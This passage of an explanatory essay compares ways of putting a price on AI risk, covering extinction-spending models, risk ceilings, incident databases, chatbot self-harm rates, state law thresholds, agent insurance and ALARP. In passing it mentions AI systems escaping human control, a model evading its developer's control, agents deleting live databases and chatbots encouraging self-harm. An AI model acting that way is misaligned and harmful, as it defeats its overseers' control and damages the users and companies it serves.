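| Extinction risk without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
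| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which by his formula would cut the risk to about 0.67%. The next table changes one input at a time.

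| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Optimal spending is zero when even the first dollar would reduce risk by less than a dollar's worth. In Jones's model this happens if the starting risk is 0.1%, or if money can remove only a fifth as much of the risk as in the baseline. He ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges above. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In August 2025 Jones told an audience that $100 billion a year was "straightforward to justify". Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business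 school, reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year.

### A mismatch of units in the model

The baseline result is inconsistent with the $10 million value per life it starts from. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, or $85,000 per person, cuts the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that cut is worth only $25,000 per person. Even the first and most effective dollars cost about $24 million per expected death avoided, so the ordinary test of comparing that cost with the value of a life would justify no spending.

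The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures income in units of ten years of GDP when he sets how well spending works, but in units of one year of consumption when he sets the value of life. This makes the benefits count ten times too heavily against the costs. With matching units, the best share to spend in the baseline is zero, and it stays at zero until the starting risk reaches about 2.4%. The 8.3% that Jones gives for a risk of 0.5% is the best share for a risk of 5%, and his 15.8% is the best share for a risk of 10%. More than three-quarters of the runs in his main simulations would give zero.

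This undermines the claim that a 1% risk justifies spending a large part of GDP, but not the broader case for spending more. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and at 5% the corrected model still gives 8.3% of GDP. His curve may also understate the effect of the first few billion dollars, since the cheapest safety measures could be far more effective than the average one. A programme of $100 billion a year for ten years would cost about $3,000 per American. At $10 million per life, it would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points, but the VSL can't be used to estimate whether it would.

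### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. They argue that the lives of the present generation are reason enough to reduce extinction risk. They object to the common argument based on the enormous number of people who might live in future, because many voters reject its premise and a government that accepted it would have to impose extreme costs on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk.

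They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI (10% over a century), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%), they get a combined risk of 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years. They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion, and assume that it would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by 0.055 points, because a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people:

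0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 American lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion, discounted at 7% a year for ten years = $646 billion

They chose cautious inputs. With a VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. However, they also calculate a value of about $412 billion by valuing each year of healthy life at $100,000, which is closer to the thresholds health economists use. At $50,000 a year, the whole package would be worth its cost only if it reduced the risk by more than 0.1 points.

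Most of the package's money would go to vaccines, protective equipment and a system for detecting new pathogens in wastewater, and only about $10 billion to AI safety and governance. With the cautious inputs, that $10 billion would be worth spending if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The authors ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They offer no measurement of what the money would achieve.

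### Trading extinction risk for growth

People who work on AI use "p(doom)" as shorthand for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much of that risk a planner acting for everyone would accept in exchange for faster growth. In their main case, AI either kills everyone at the start or raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year.

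The answer depends almost entirely on risk aversion, which in their model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With low risk aversion (a coefficient of 1), the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. At 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner would accept 0.28%, and at 2 about 0.001%. Jones found the same pattern in 2024. People with low risk aversion would accept a risk of up to 33%, and more cautious people at most 2%. But he found that even cautious people would accept a 25% risk if AI halved death rates from other causes.

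Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If the risk is 1% at the start and another 1% after 50 years, the planner would give up 25%. These are shares of an economy growing by 30% a year, so people who gave up 87.5% would be back to their original consumption within seven years. The percentages are not comparable with Jones's shares of today's GDP.

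The tolerated risk of 0.28% also depends on the level of consumption at which the model treats life as no better than death. Growiec and Prettner set this level at subsistence, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times as much. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so subsistence would be little more than a dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people would already have 99.5% of the maximum benefit they could get from consumption, so growth could add almost nothing. If subsistence were $1,000 a year, the same formula would give a tolerated risk of about 8%. The willingness to pay changes less, falling from 87.5% to about 75%.

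### From $50,000 to $10 million per life

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a much lower price. It compares the economic damage in 12 scenarios where people lose control of AI. For human extinction, it uses a figure of $600 trillion from a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000. That total implies 12 billion lives. The paper averages Posner's figure with the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, to get $543.5 trillion.

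The two numbers are close only because Posner puts such a low price on a life, so neither confirms the other. At $10 million per life, his 12 billion lives would be worth $120,000 trillion, or about 250 times the world's wealth. The table instead uses the present population of about 8 billion. The middle row scales the American figure down in proportion to world GDP per person, since people with lower incomes can pay less to reduce risk.

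| Value per life | Value of 8 billion lives | Cut in extinction risk that would justify spending $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $400 trillion | 1 in 400 |
| $1.6 million | $13,000 trillion | 1 in 13,000 |
| $10 million | $80,000 trillion | 1 in 80,000 |

The choice does little harm in the *Playbook*, which uses it only to place scenarios on a logarithmic chart. On that scale, extinction would move from about 100 to 115. But a factor of 200 could determine whether a government spends $1 trillion.

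### Small risks, large risks and the limit of wealth

Economists usually derive a VSL from risks of around 1 in 10,000. At $10 million per life, a person would pay $1,000 to avoid such a risk, which most Americans could manage. Jones's 1% risk is a hundred times larger, and many people would have to sell their home to pay $100,000 to avoid it. Each further dollar would hurt more than the last, so the amount people would pay cannot keep rising in proportion to the risk. Jones's full model includes this effect and gives 15.8% of GDP for his baseline, while a simplified version that largely ignores it gives 40%.

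Multiplying a VSL of $10 million by the world's population values preventing certain extinction at $80,000 trillion, which nobody could pay because it is more than 700 years of the world's output. But a price for small reductions in risk doesn't require anybody to pay the total, just as the VSL doesn't assume that people have $10 million. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost each American about $1,200 and reduce their risk of death by 5.5 in 10,000, which is fairly close to the range where economists have evidence. Shulman and Thornley's use of the VSL is therefore much better supported than Jones's. The NRC similarly limits its price per person-rem to small risks spread over a population.

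The budget limit also applies only to what people would pay. If a company wants to expose them to a new risk, it may be fairer to ask what they would accept as compensation, and that amount has no upper limit. Many people would refuse any sum for a large enough chance of death.

A VSL describes a payment made in advance, so the fact that no one could collect compensation after extinction matters less than it may seem. A person who dies in a car crash can't collect compensation either. The difference is that extinction would kill everyone else too. People who risk their lives for higher wages usually expect their families to survive and benefit from the money, and wage studies measure the extra pay they accept on those terms.

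A price per life also treats a 1% chance that all 8 billion people die as equal to the certain death of 80 million, since the expected deaths are the same. Many people would consider the chance of extinction far worse, because nobody would be left to recover. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for this preference, which is that a population can replace individuals who die separately, but not if everyone dies together. The person-sievert doesn't account for how dose is spread across people, which the ICRP tried to correct with its beta term. Jones's calculation with one future generation makes a similar correction and nearly doubles his recommended spending.

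### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a more radical problem in a 2009 argument about climate change. Extreme disasters are rare, so there is too little data to know how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as its size increases. If the probability falls slowly enough, the distribution has a "fat tail" and the expected loss has no upper bound.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 trillion, a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds $100 billion to the expected loss, so the sum grows without limit if the list never ends. A cost-benefit analysis would then justify spending any amount on prevention.

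As Weitzman recognised, putting a finite value on humanity's survival ends the list, but the value chosen can then determine the answer. If the list stops below $400 trillion, Posner's price for 8 billion lives, the expected loss in the example is $300 billion. If it stops below $80,000 trillion, the expected loss is $500 billion, which is not very different. But if the probability only halves each time the loss grows tenfold, the expected loss is about $3 trillion with the lower limit and $78 trillion with the higher one.

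Infinite values can also favour taking extreme risks. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a risk aversion of 0.7 and a discount rate of 1% make the prosperous future infinitely valuable, so the planner would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty to reach it.

### Probabilities from opinion

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and there are no past cases from which to estimate it. The published guesses that Growiec and Prettner collect range from under 0.01%, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to over 95%, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. They break the risk into four developments: AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work, it takes over the main decisions, its goals conflict with human welfare, or, if they do not at first, they come to conflict later and nobody can correct them. Setting each probability at 50% gives a total of 19%, but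 this assumes complete ignorance about every development, so the total is not a real estimate. Shulman and Thornley add that AI researchers' answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in the wording.

They reply that the probability often only has to exceed some low value. This is convincing for cheap measures, since $10 billion for AI safety could be worthwhile at almost any estimate of the risk except LeCun's. It does not help decide whether to spend several per cent of GDP, because the answer then depends on the exact estimate. In the corrected version of Jones's model, people who put the risk at 2% would spend nothing, while those who put it at 5% would spend 8.3% of GDP a year.

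The effect of the spending is even less certain than the risk. According to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The NRC staff, by contrast, could simulate how much radioactive caesium a filter would catch.

### A ceiling on risk

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, does not use a price for extinction. He starts from a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors judging compliance. He adds a rule that no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a regulator may not want a rival country to take the lead.

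In his model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research, which lowers the danger from all later models. His scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control along the way. The ceiling is about 4.9% a month for three companies together.

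Without any safety research, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling would take 17.2 of the 30 months before the deadline. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

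Gan finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The laboratory spends a year on safety alone and then follows its original development schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples every year, so by then capability research needs an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research can use the rest. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports these two figures without converting one into the other.

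*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), also by Gan, instead holds constant what customers give up. If they lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower.

Either method spares a regulator from choosing between $50,000 and $10 million per life, but somebody still has to choose the ceiling. A monthly ceiling also permits more risk than it appears to. A danger that stayed at 4.9% a month for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan's policy reaches 8% only because the danger is far below the ceiling until the last few months. Assessors would also have to estimate each month's danger without anything like a radiation badge, so a ceiling depends on expert opinion as much as a price does.

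The two approaches also differ on how much risk is acceptable. The AI Futures Project's example ceiling allows a 1% monthly risk of extinction. At Jones's price of $10 million per life, that risk amounts to a loss of $100,000 per person each month, more than an average American's share of a year's GDP.

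## Prices for AI incidents in records, law and insurance

No past case can show what avoiding human extinction is worth. But AI systems have already caused many smaller harms, and people have recorded well over a thousand. If regulators knew how often an AI system causes harm per mile or per conversation, and how severe the harm is, they could price its use, much as the NRC priced a person-rem.

Most records of AI incidents come from the press. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD runs a similar monitor of news reports. The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades the severity of incidents from the AI Incident Database.

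### What counts as one incident

An entry in these databases can cover one victim or many thousands. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were about individual people, three described safety tests in which testers provoked the bad replies, and three were general reports.

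When the researchers counted instances of harm instead of entries, the 2025 total was between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of these came from two of the general reports, one of which was OpenAI's statement about how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal thinking. A price per incident would assign the same amount to that entry as to an entry for a single death.

The number of entries also depends on what journalists choose to cover. Abraham, Chen and colleagues checked this with self-driving cars in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). California requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days. Between 2019 and early 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The two series hardly moved together (a correlation of 0.12),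 and allowing for late press reports did not raise the correlation much. The researchers also sorted the months into six phases, such as rare occurrence and rapid expansion. The two records gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

Self-driving cars belong to a few well-known companies and crash in public, so press reports are unlikely to cover harm in private conversations any better than they cover those crashes.

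The law does little to fill the gap. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union requires reports of serious incidents from some AI companies, but the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law and a New York law that applies from 2027 cover only a few developers. As of May 2026 no other jurisdiction required reports of AI incidents.

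### Grades that nobody can add up

The MIT tracker grades each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy. It gives separate grades for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker in June 2026.

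A grade of 4 is worse than a grade of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so adding grades requires an assumption about how much worse each one is. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a grade of 1 and ten have a grade of 5. If the grades are points, the ten worst incidents account for 50 of the two groups' 1,216 points, or 4%. If each grade is ten times as bad as the one below it, the ten worst account for 100,000 of 101,166 points, or 99%. A regulator would direct its money at minor losses in the first case and at rare large ones in the second.

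Giudici and colleagues rank the kinds of harm by how the incidents are spread across the grades, without adding the grades. Their two methods give nearly opposite rankings. The first produces a higher score when more incidents have high grades. For direct harm, it puts malicious content first and environmental harm last. The second measures how unevenly the incidents are spread across the grades, combining the direct, indirect and inferred versions. It puts environmental harm first, at 0.461, and malicious content last, at 0.359.

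Under the formula used by Giudici and colleagues, a kind of harm whose incidents all had the same grade would score 0.462, even if that grade was the lowest. Environmental harm scores close to this because nearly every incident has the same low grade. The researchers warn that a high score does not mean greater severity, but they still suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination when people set priorities. Their score is not a good reason to start with environmental harm.

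*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, used a different collection of incidents and ranked political and physical harm highest. Vei and colleagues also note that curators often grade the same incident differently because they have incomplete information. The grades would therefore be unreliable even if everyone agreed on how to add them.

### Harm per conversation

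Mengesha and colleagues calculated a rate for chatbots and self-harm as epidemiologists do, by dividing cases by exposure, which they measured in conversations. They estimated that the number of Americans who used a chatbot each week rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to all chatbots and got about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

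The researchers then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that the chatbot replied badly about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

Total harm rose by two-thirds while harm per conversation fell by almost half. Someone looking only at the total would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous. Allowing for errors in the estimates, Mengesha and colleagues put 59% weight on the conclusion that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, and 32% on the conclusion that the data could not settle the matter.

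The calculation uses less independent evidence than it appears to in the table. The same user numbers go into both the harm and the exposure, so they cancel out in the division. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes only from OpenAI's own test results, averaged over each year. OpenAI ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The 0.15% share is also one company's figure, from October 2025, and the calculation applies it to both years and to every other company's chatbot.

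Even if the 4 million figure were exact, it would count bad replies, not injuries. Setting a price requires the equivalent of the risk per sievert, the chance that a bad reply leads someone to harm themselves. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a bad reply would be worth $10 if one in a million led to a death, and $1,000 if one in 10,000 did. The records can't narrow down this chance. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general reports from the OECD's 77 matching entries for 2025, which left three cases with four victims.

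### A price per mile

Self-driving cars come much closer to having a usable unit. Companies report the miles their cars drive, road-safety agencies already sort injuries by severity, and the US Department of Transportation values injuries as fractions of a VSL.

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles in a year and its crashes kill one person, seriously injure ten and slightly injure 100, with $10 million of damage to property. Suppose also that a serious injury counts as a tenth of a death and a slight one as 0.3%. The harm is then:

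$10 million + (10 × $1 million) + (100 × $30,000) + $10 million = $33 million, or 33 cents a mile

An extra sensor that prevented a fifth of this harm would be worth 6.6 cents a mile, so the operator should fit it if it costs less than that. This is the ICRP's stopping rule with miles in place of person-sievert.

The price of 33 cents a mile applies only to this fleet's mix of roads, because a mile on a motorway is less risky than a mile past a school. It is also a gross figure, which does not subtract the harm human drivers would have caused over the same distance. If that harm were $50 million, the fleet would have saved 17 cents a mile. Real data are also noisy. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents per million miles in California fell between late 2020 and late 2024, but a trend of that size would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the true rate had not changed.

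The table compares what would be needed to price other kinds of harm.

| What a price needs | Self-driving crashes in California | Chatbots and self-harm | Deepfakes | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reports of harm | Yes, the law requires them | No | No | No |
| A measure of use | Miles driven | Conversations, estimated mainly from one company's figures | No direct measure | Number of automated decisions, seldom published |
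| Grades that can be added | Injuries as fractions of a death | Possible for injuries, but not for bad replies | Dollars for fraud, nothing for humiliation | Dollars for lost income, nothing for unequal treatment |

Deepfakes are fake images, sound or video made with AI. Abraham and colleagues had to measure their use by counting the stars that eight pieces of free software had received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is roughly a bookmark. Stars don't measure how many fakes people made, so a price per star would be useless. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the trend in deepfake scams and concluded that they could not classify it.

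Discrimination can cause some harms that are easy to price and others that are not. Vei and colleagues describe how the Dutch authorities wrongly treated thousands of families as having cheated on childcare benefits. An official can add up the money those families lost, but there is no agreed scale for the severity of the unequal treatment they suffered.

### The billion-dollar line

Dollar figures for AI harm already appear in law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, it defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The 2026 amended text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education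 (RAISE) Act uses the same two figures.

Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person, about twice the VSL that American agencies use. The result differs for earlier drafts and for company policies. An earlier version of SB 53 had a threshold of more than 100 people, according to another analysis for the California Assembly. New York's law as first passed had a threshold of 100 or more, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. OpenAI has one definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, and another in its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out its own approach to severe risks.

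| Definition | People | Money | Money divided by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (earlier version) and RAISE Act (2025) | About 100 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 (final) and RAISE Act (2026) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, for legal duties | More than 50 dead | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, for its own policy | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $20 million to $450 million |

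These thresholds do not put a price on life. California and New York halved the casualty threshold and left the dollar threshold unchanged. If the two together set a price, that change would have doubled the value of a life.

An incident needs to pass only one of the two thresholds. The laws do not let an official add deaths and damage together, as an exchange rate would. Suppose an AI-assisted attack kills 40 people and destroys property worth $900 million. At $20 million per death, the total harm is $1.7 billion, but the attack passes neither threshold. An incident that seriously injures 51 people and damages nothing passes one. The laws count a serious injury the same as a death, so the implied price also depends on which of the two occurs. If a serious injury is a tenth as bad as a death, 50 of them equal five deaths, and the implied price is $200 million per death.

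Dose limits work in a similar way. The American limit for workers is 50 times the limit for the public, but that does not make a dose to a member of the public worth 50 times as much as the same dose to a worker. A limit marks where certain duties begin, and its level can reflect fairness, convenience or compromise.

The New York law also covers only particular kinds of events, such as expert-level help with weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. Sixty suicides after sixty separate conversations would not be a single incident and would not fit the listed conduct. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies can be fined for failing to publish or report, making false statements or breaking their own safety frameworks, but the law does not tie the fines to the cost of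 any resulting damage.

The law will also add little to the public record. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information rules. The responsible office will publish only anonymised, combined information, once a year from 2028.

### What an insurer would charge

An insurance premium is a price for risk that somebody actually pays. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate premiums for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing code or moving money. Agents have already deleted companies' live databases. Xu and colleagues say that AI providers often disclaim responsibility for such losses and that existing cyber and software insurance mainly covers data breaches, outages and professional errors.

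In their method, the insurer prices one task by one customer, because the same mistake may be harmless in a test system and ruinous at a bank. The insurer scores each action by how hard it would be to reverse, how much it could affect and a few other features. The score gives a chance of loss. The premium is:

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

L is the amount the insurer would have to pay, E[L] is its average, θ is a margin, and CVaR₉₅ is the average payment in the worst 5% of cases. The last term, weighted by λ, covers the cost of the capital an insurer has to hold against bad outcomes.

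Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of destroying data worth $500,000. The expected harm is $5,000. The customer bears the first $50,000, and the policy pays no more than $300,000. The insurer expects to be able to attribute 80% of the loss to the agent, and the customer keeps a 10% share. The payment after an accident is then $300,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 = $216,000, and its average is $2,160. In the worst 5% of cases, the average payment is $43,200. With a margin of 20% and a λ of 0.3, the premium comes to:

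(1.2 × $2,160) + (0.3 × $43,200) = $15,552

The premium is three times the expected harm. Without the last term it would be $2,592, about half the expected harm. Neither figure measures how bad the accident is for society, because the premium reflects the contract's exclusions and the insurer's need for capital.

Premiums also have a different purpose from an alpha value, which determines how much to spend on preventing harm. A premium moves the cost of harm to someone else. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, more accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses, which fell only when people reviewed or restricted risky actions before the agent took them. The researchers decide when to intervene with a rule much like the ICRP's, under which the expected claims avoided must be at least as large as the extra cost of intervening. On 1,000 records of real coding tasks, this rule gave the same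 protection as a panel of AI reviewers while sending 19% of tasks for review instead of 51%.

The pricing results are less convincing. The average pricing error fell from $17,700 with one price for every customer to $569 with the new method. But insurers have no history of settled claims for AI agents, so Xu and colleagues generated the losses with their own rules. Those rules use the same action scores as the method, so a small error was to be expected. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, which supports the rules but not the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues present the results as a comparison of policies, not as final rates.

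They would insure only agents with a defined job, limited permissions and a record of comparable tasks. They would exclude open-ended exploration, self-improving systems and agents that set their own goals, because an insurer has nothing to compare them with. A faulty update could also break the same model for every customer at once, just as the loss of power at Fukushima disabled several reactors together, and insuring more customers would not spread that risk. The researchers suggest handling such losses through payment limits, exclusions, reinsurance or government support. Ordinary insurance would therefore put a price on deleted databases, but not on the loss-of-control disasters that the New York and California laws address.

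### Underwriting a disaster that has not happened

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, want insurers to estimate those larger risks as well, even if nobody buys a policy. They model this on an exercise under the American terrorism insurance programme. In the 2024 exercise, each insurer had to estimate its losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta spread radioactive caesium-137 for about 10 kilometres downwind.

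For AI, one team would write equally detailed stories, such as one in which an attacker makes a nerve agent with a model's help and spreads it on the New York subway. Carpenter and colleagues want a group of underwriters, independent of the writers, to estimate how likely each story is and what it would cost. An agency would publish the results, update its overall estimate of the risk and commission the next story.

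The method has an advantage over asking experts for one probability of catastrophe, because critics can object to a particular step in a story. Detail can also correct exaggerated fears, since every added condition makes a story less likely. But the terrorism exercise mostly requires estimates of losses, which insurers can make because they know which buildings they cover. The AI version also requires probabilities, and underwriters have no more past cases than anyone else. Each detailed story covers only a small fraction of the possible disasters, so the total depends on how many stories the writers think of and on what the agency assumes about the disasters they leave out.

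### Damages as a price

Courts also assign money values to harm. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 American case in which a tugboat without a working radio receiver lost its cargo. Most tugs lacked one too, but the court found the owner careless, partly because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. The ICRP later asked operators to make the same comparison, but the judges made it after the loss. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts could judge AI developers in the same way, using published safety standards as evidence of what is reasonable.

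A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has the same reason to prevent that harm as an operator with a correct alpha value. In practice it will pay for less, because courts award damages only when the victim is known and the cause is proved. Alpha also covers people nobody will ever identify, such as those who get cancer from a small dose. If only one victim in ten can prove a case, expected damages are a tenth of the harm. The New York law gives victims no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights in place.

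Very large disasters weaken the incentive further, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. The nuclear industry has had a legal version of this problem since 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act capped liability for a reactor accident at the most that the industry could insure. The cap made compensation quicker and more certain, but it meant that operators didn't have to pay for any damage above it.

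## Applying "as low as reasonably practicable" to AI systems

British courts also compare the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes, but they weight the comparison towards safety. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The law required mine owners to make such roads secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The owner could escape liability only by proving a "gross disproportion" between the two, meaning that the burden of prevention far outweighed the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not proved this.

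Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and regulators built three bands of risk around it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes these bands. In the top band, a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. In the middle band, the operator may stop reducing the risk only when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the bottom band, the risk is broadly acceptable and the operator normally need not do more. For a British nuclear plant, the middle band runs from a 1 in 1 million to a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing a member of the public.

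### The disproportion factor

Under the ICRP's X + Y rule, an operator stops when the next piece of protection costs more than the harm it prevents. Under ALARP the operator has to buy that piece as well, as long as:

extra cost ≤ g × value of the harm avoided

Here g is the disproportion factor. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, has never set a value for it, but practitioners commonly use figures between 2 and 10, with higher figures for greater risks.

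In the ICRP's uranium mine example, an alpha of $20,000 per person-sievert led to option 1, the cheapest ventilation the dose limit allowed. Multiplying alpha by a factor of 2 leads to option 2, a factor of 3 to option 3, a factor of 5 to option 4, and a factor of 10 to option 5. The ICRP eventually chose option 3 for other reasons.

The NRC's decision on reactor vents also fits this rule. The better vents cost 2.6 times their estimated benefit. Adding a filter would have cost another $14.1 million for $562,000 of extra benefit, or 25 times as much. If the staff had accepted costs up to any fixed multiple of the benefit from 3 to 10, they could have justified the vents and rejected the filters without appealing to qualitative factors.

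Applying a factor of 3 gives the same result as tripling alpha, but ALARP keeps the value of the harm separate from the premium for safety, so a critic can dispute either one. EDF's flat price of €4,500 per person-millisievert combines the two. ALARP also puts the burden of proof on the operator, and in the top band it gives cost no weight.

### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, want developers to define risk thresholds, meaning limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. They present ALARP as one of several possible tests for risks that fall between two such thresholds. They report the usual criticisms that the rule is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. They don't say how much the cost of safeguards should count, which they treat as a value judgement that regulators or companies have to make before setting a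 threshold.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan introduce ALARP through the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. The researchers object that AI safety cases mostly cover a system's release, but should cover its whole life, from design to retirement.

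Feakins and colleagues use weapons as an example of residual risk. A developer can't remove every dangerous fact from a model's training data, so it adds successive rounds of safety training. A "risk owner" then has to accept the remaining risk or pay for more protection, and record the decision. Feakins and colleagues don't calculate when the next safeguard would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

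### Inspecting welds with an AI model

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, do make such a calculation. Several of them work at HSE, the regulator that enforces ALARP. Their example is a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds, and they compare three ways of using it:

- an inspector checks every image for £350 and, by assumption, never makes a mistake;
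- the model works alone;
- the model works with an inspector, who checks an image only when the model reports one of the two more serious defects, cracking or lack of penetration (weld metal that does not reach through the joint).

The table gives the expected cost per image, including inspection, repairs and later failures.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Model and inspector |
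|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity (gas bubbles) | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

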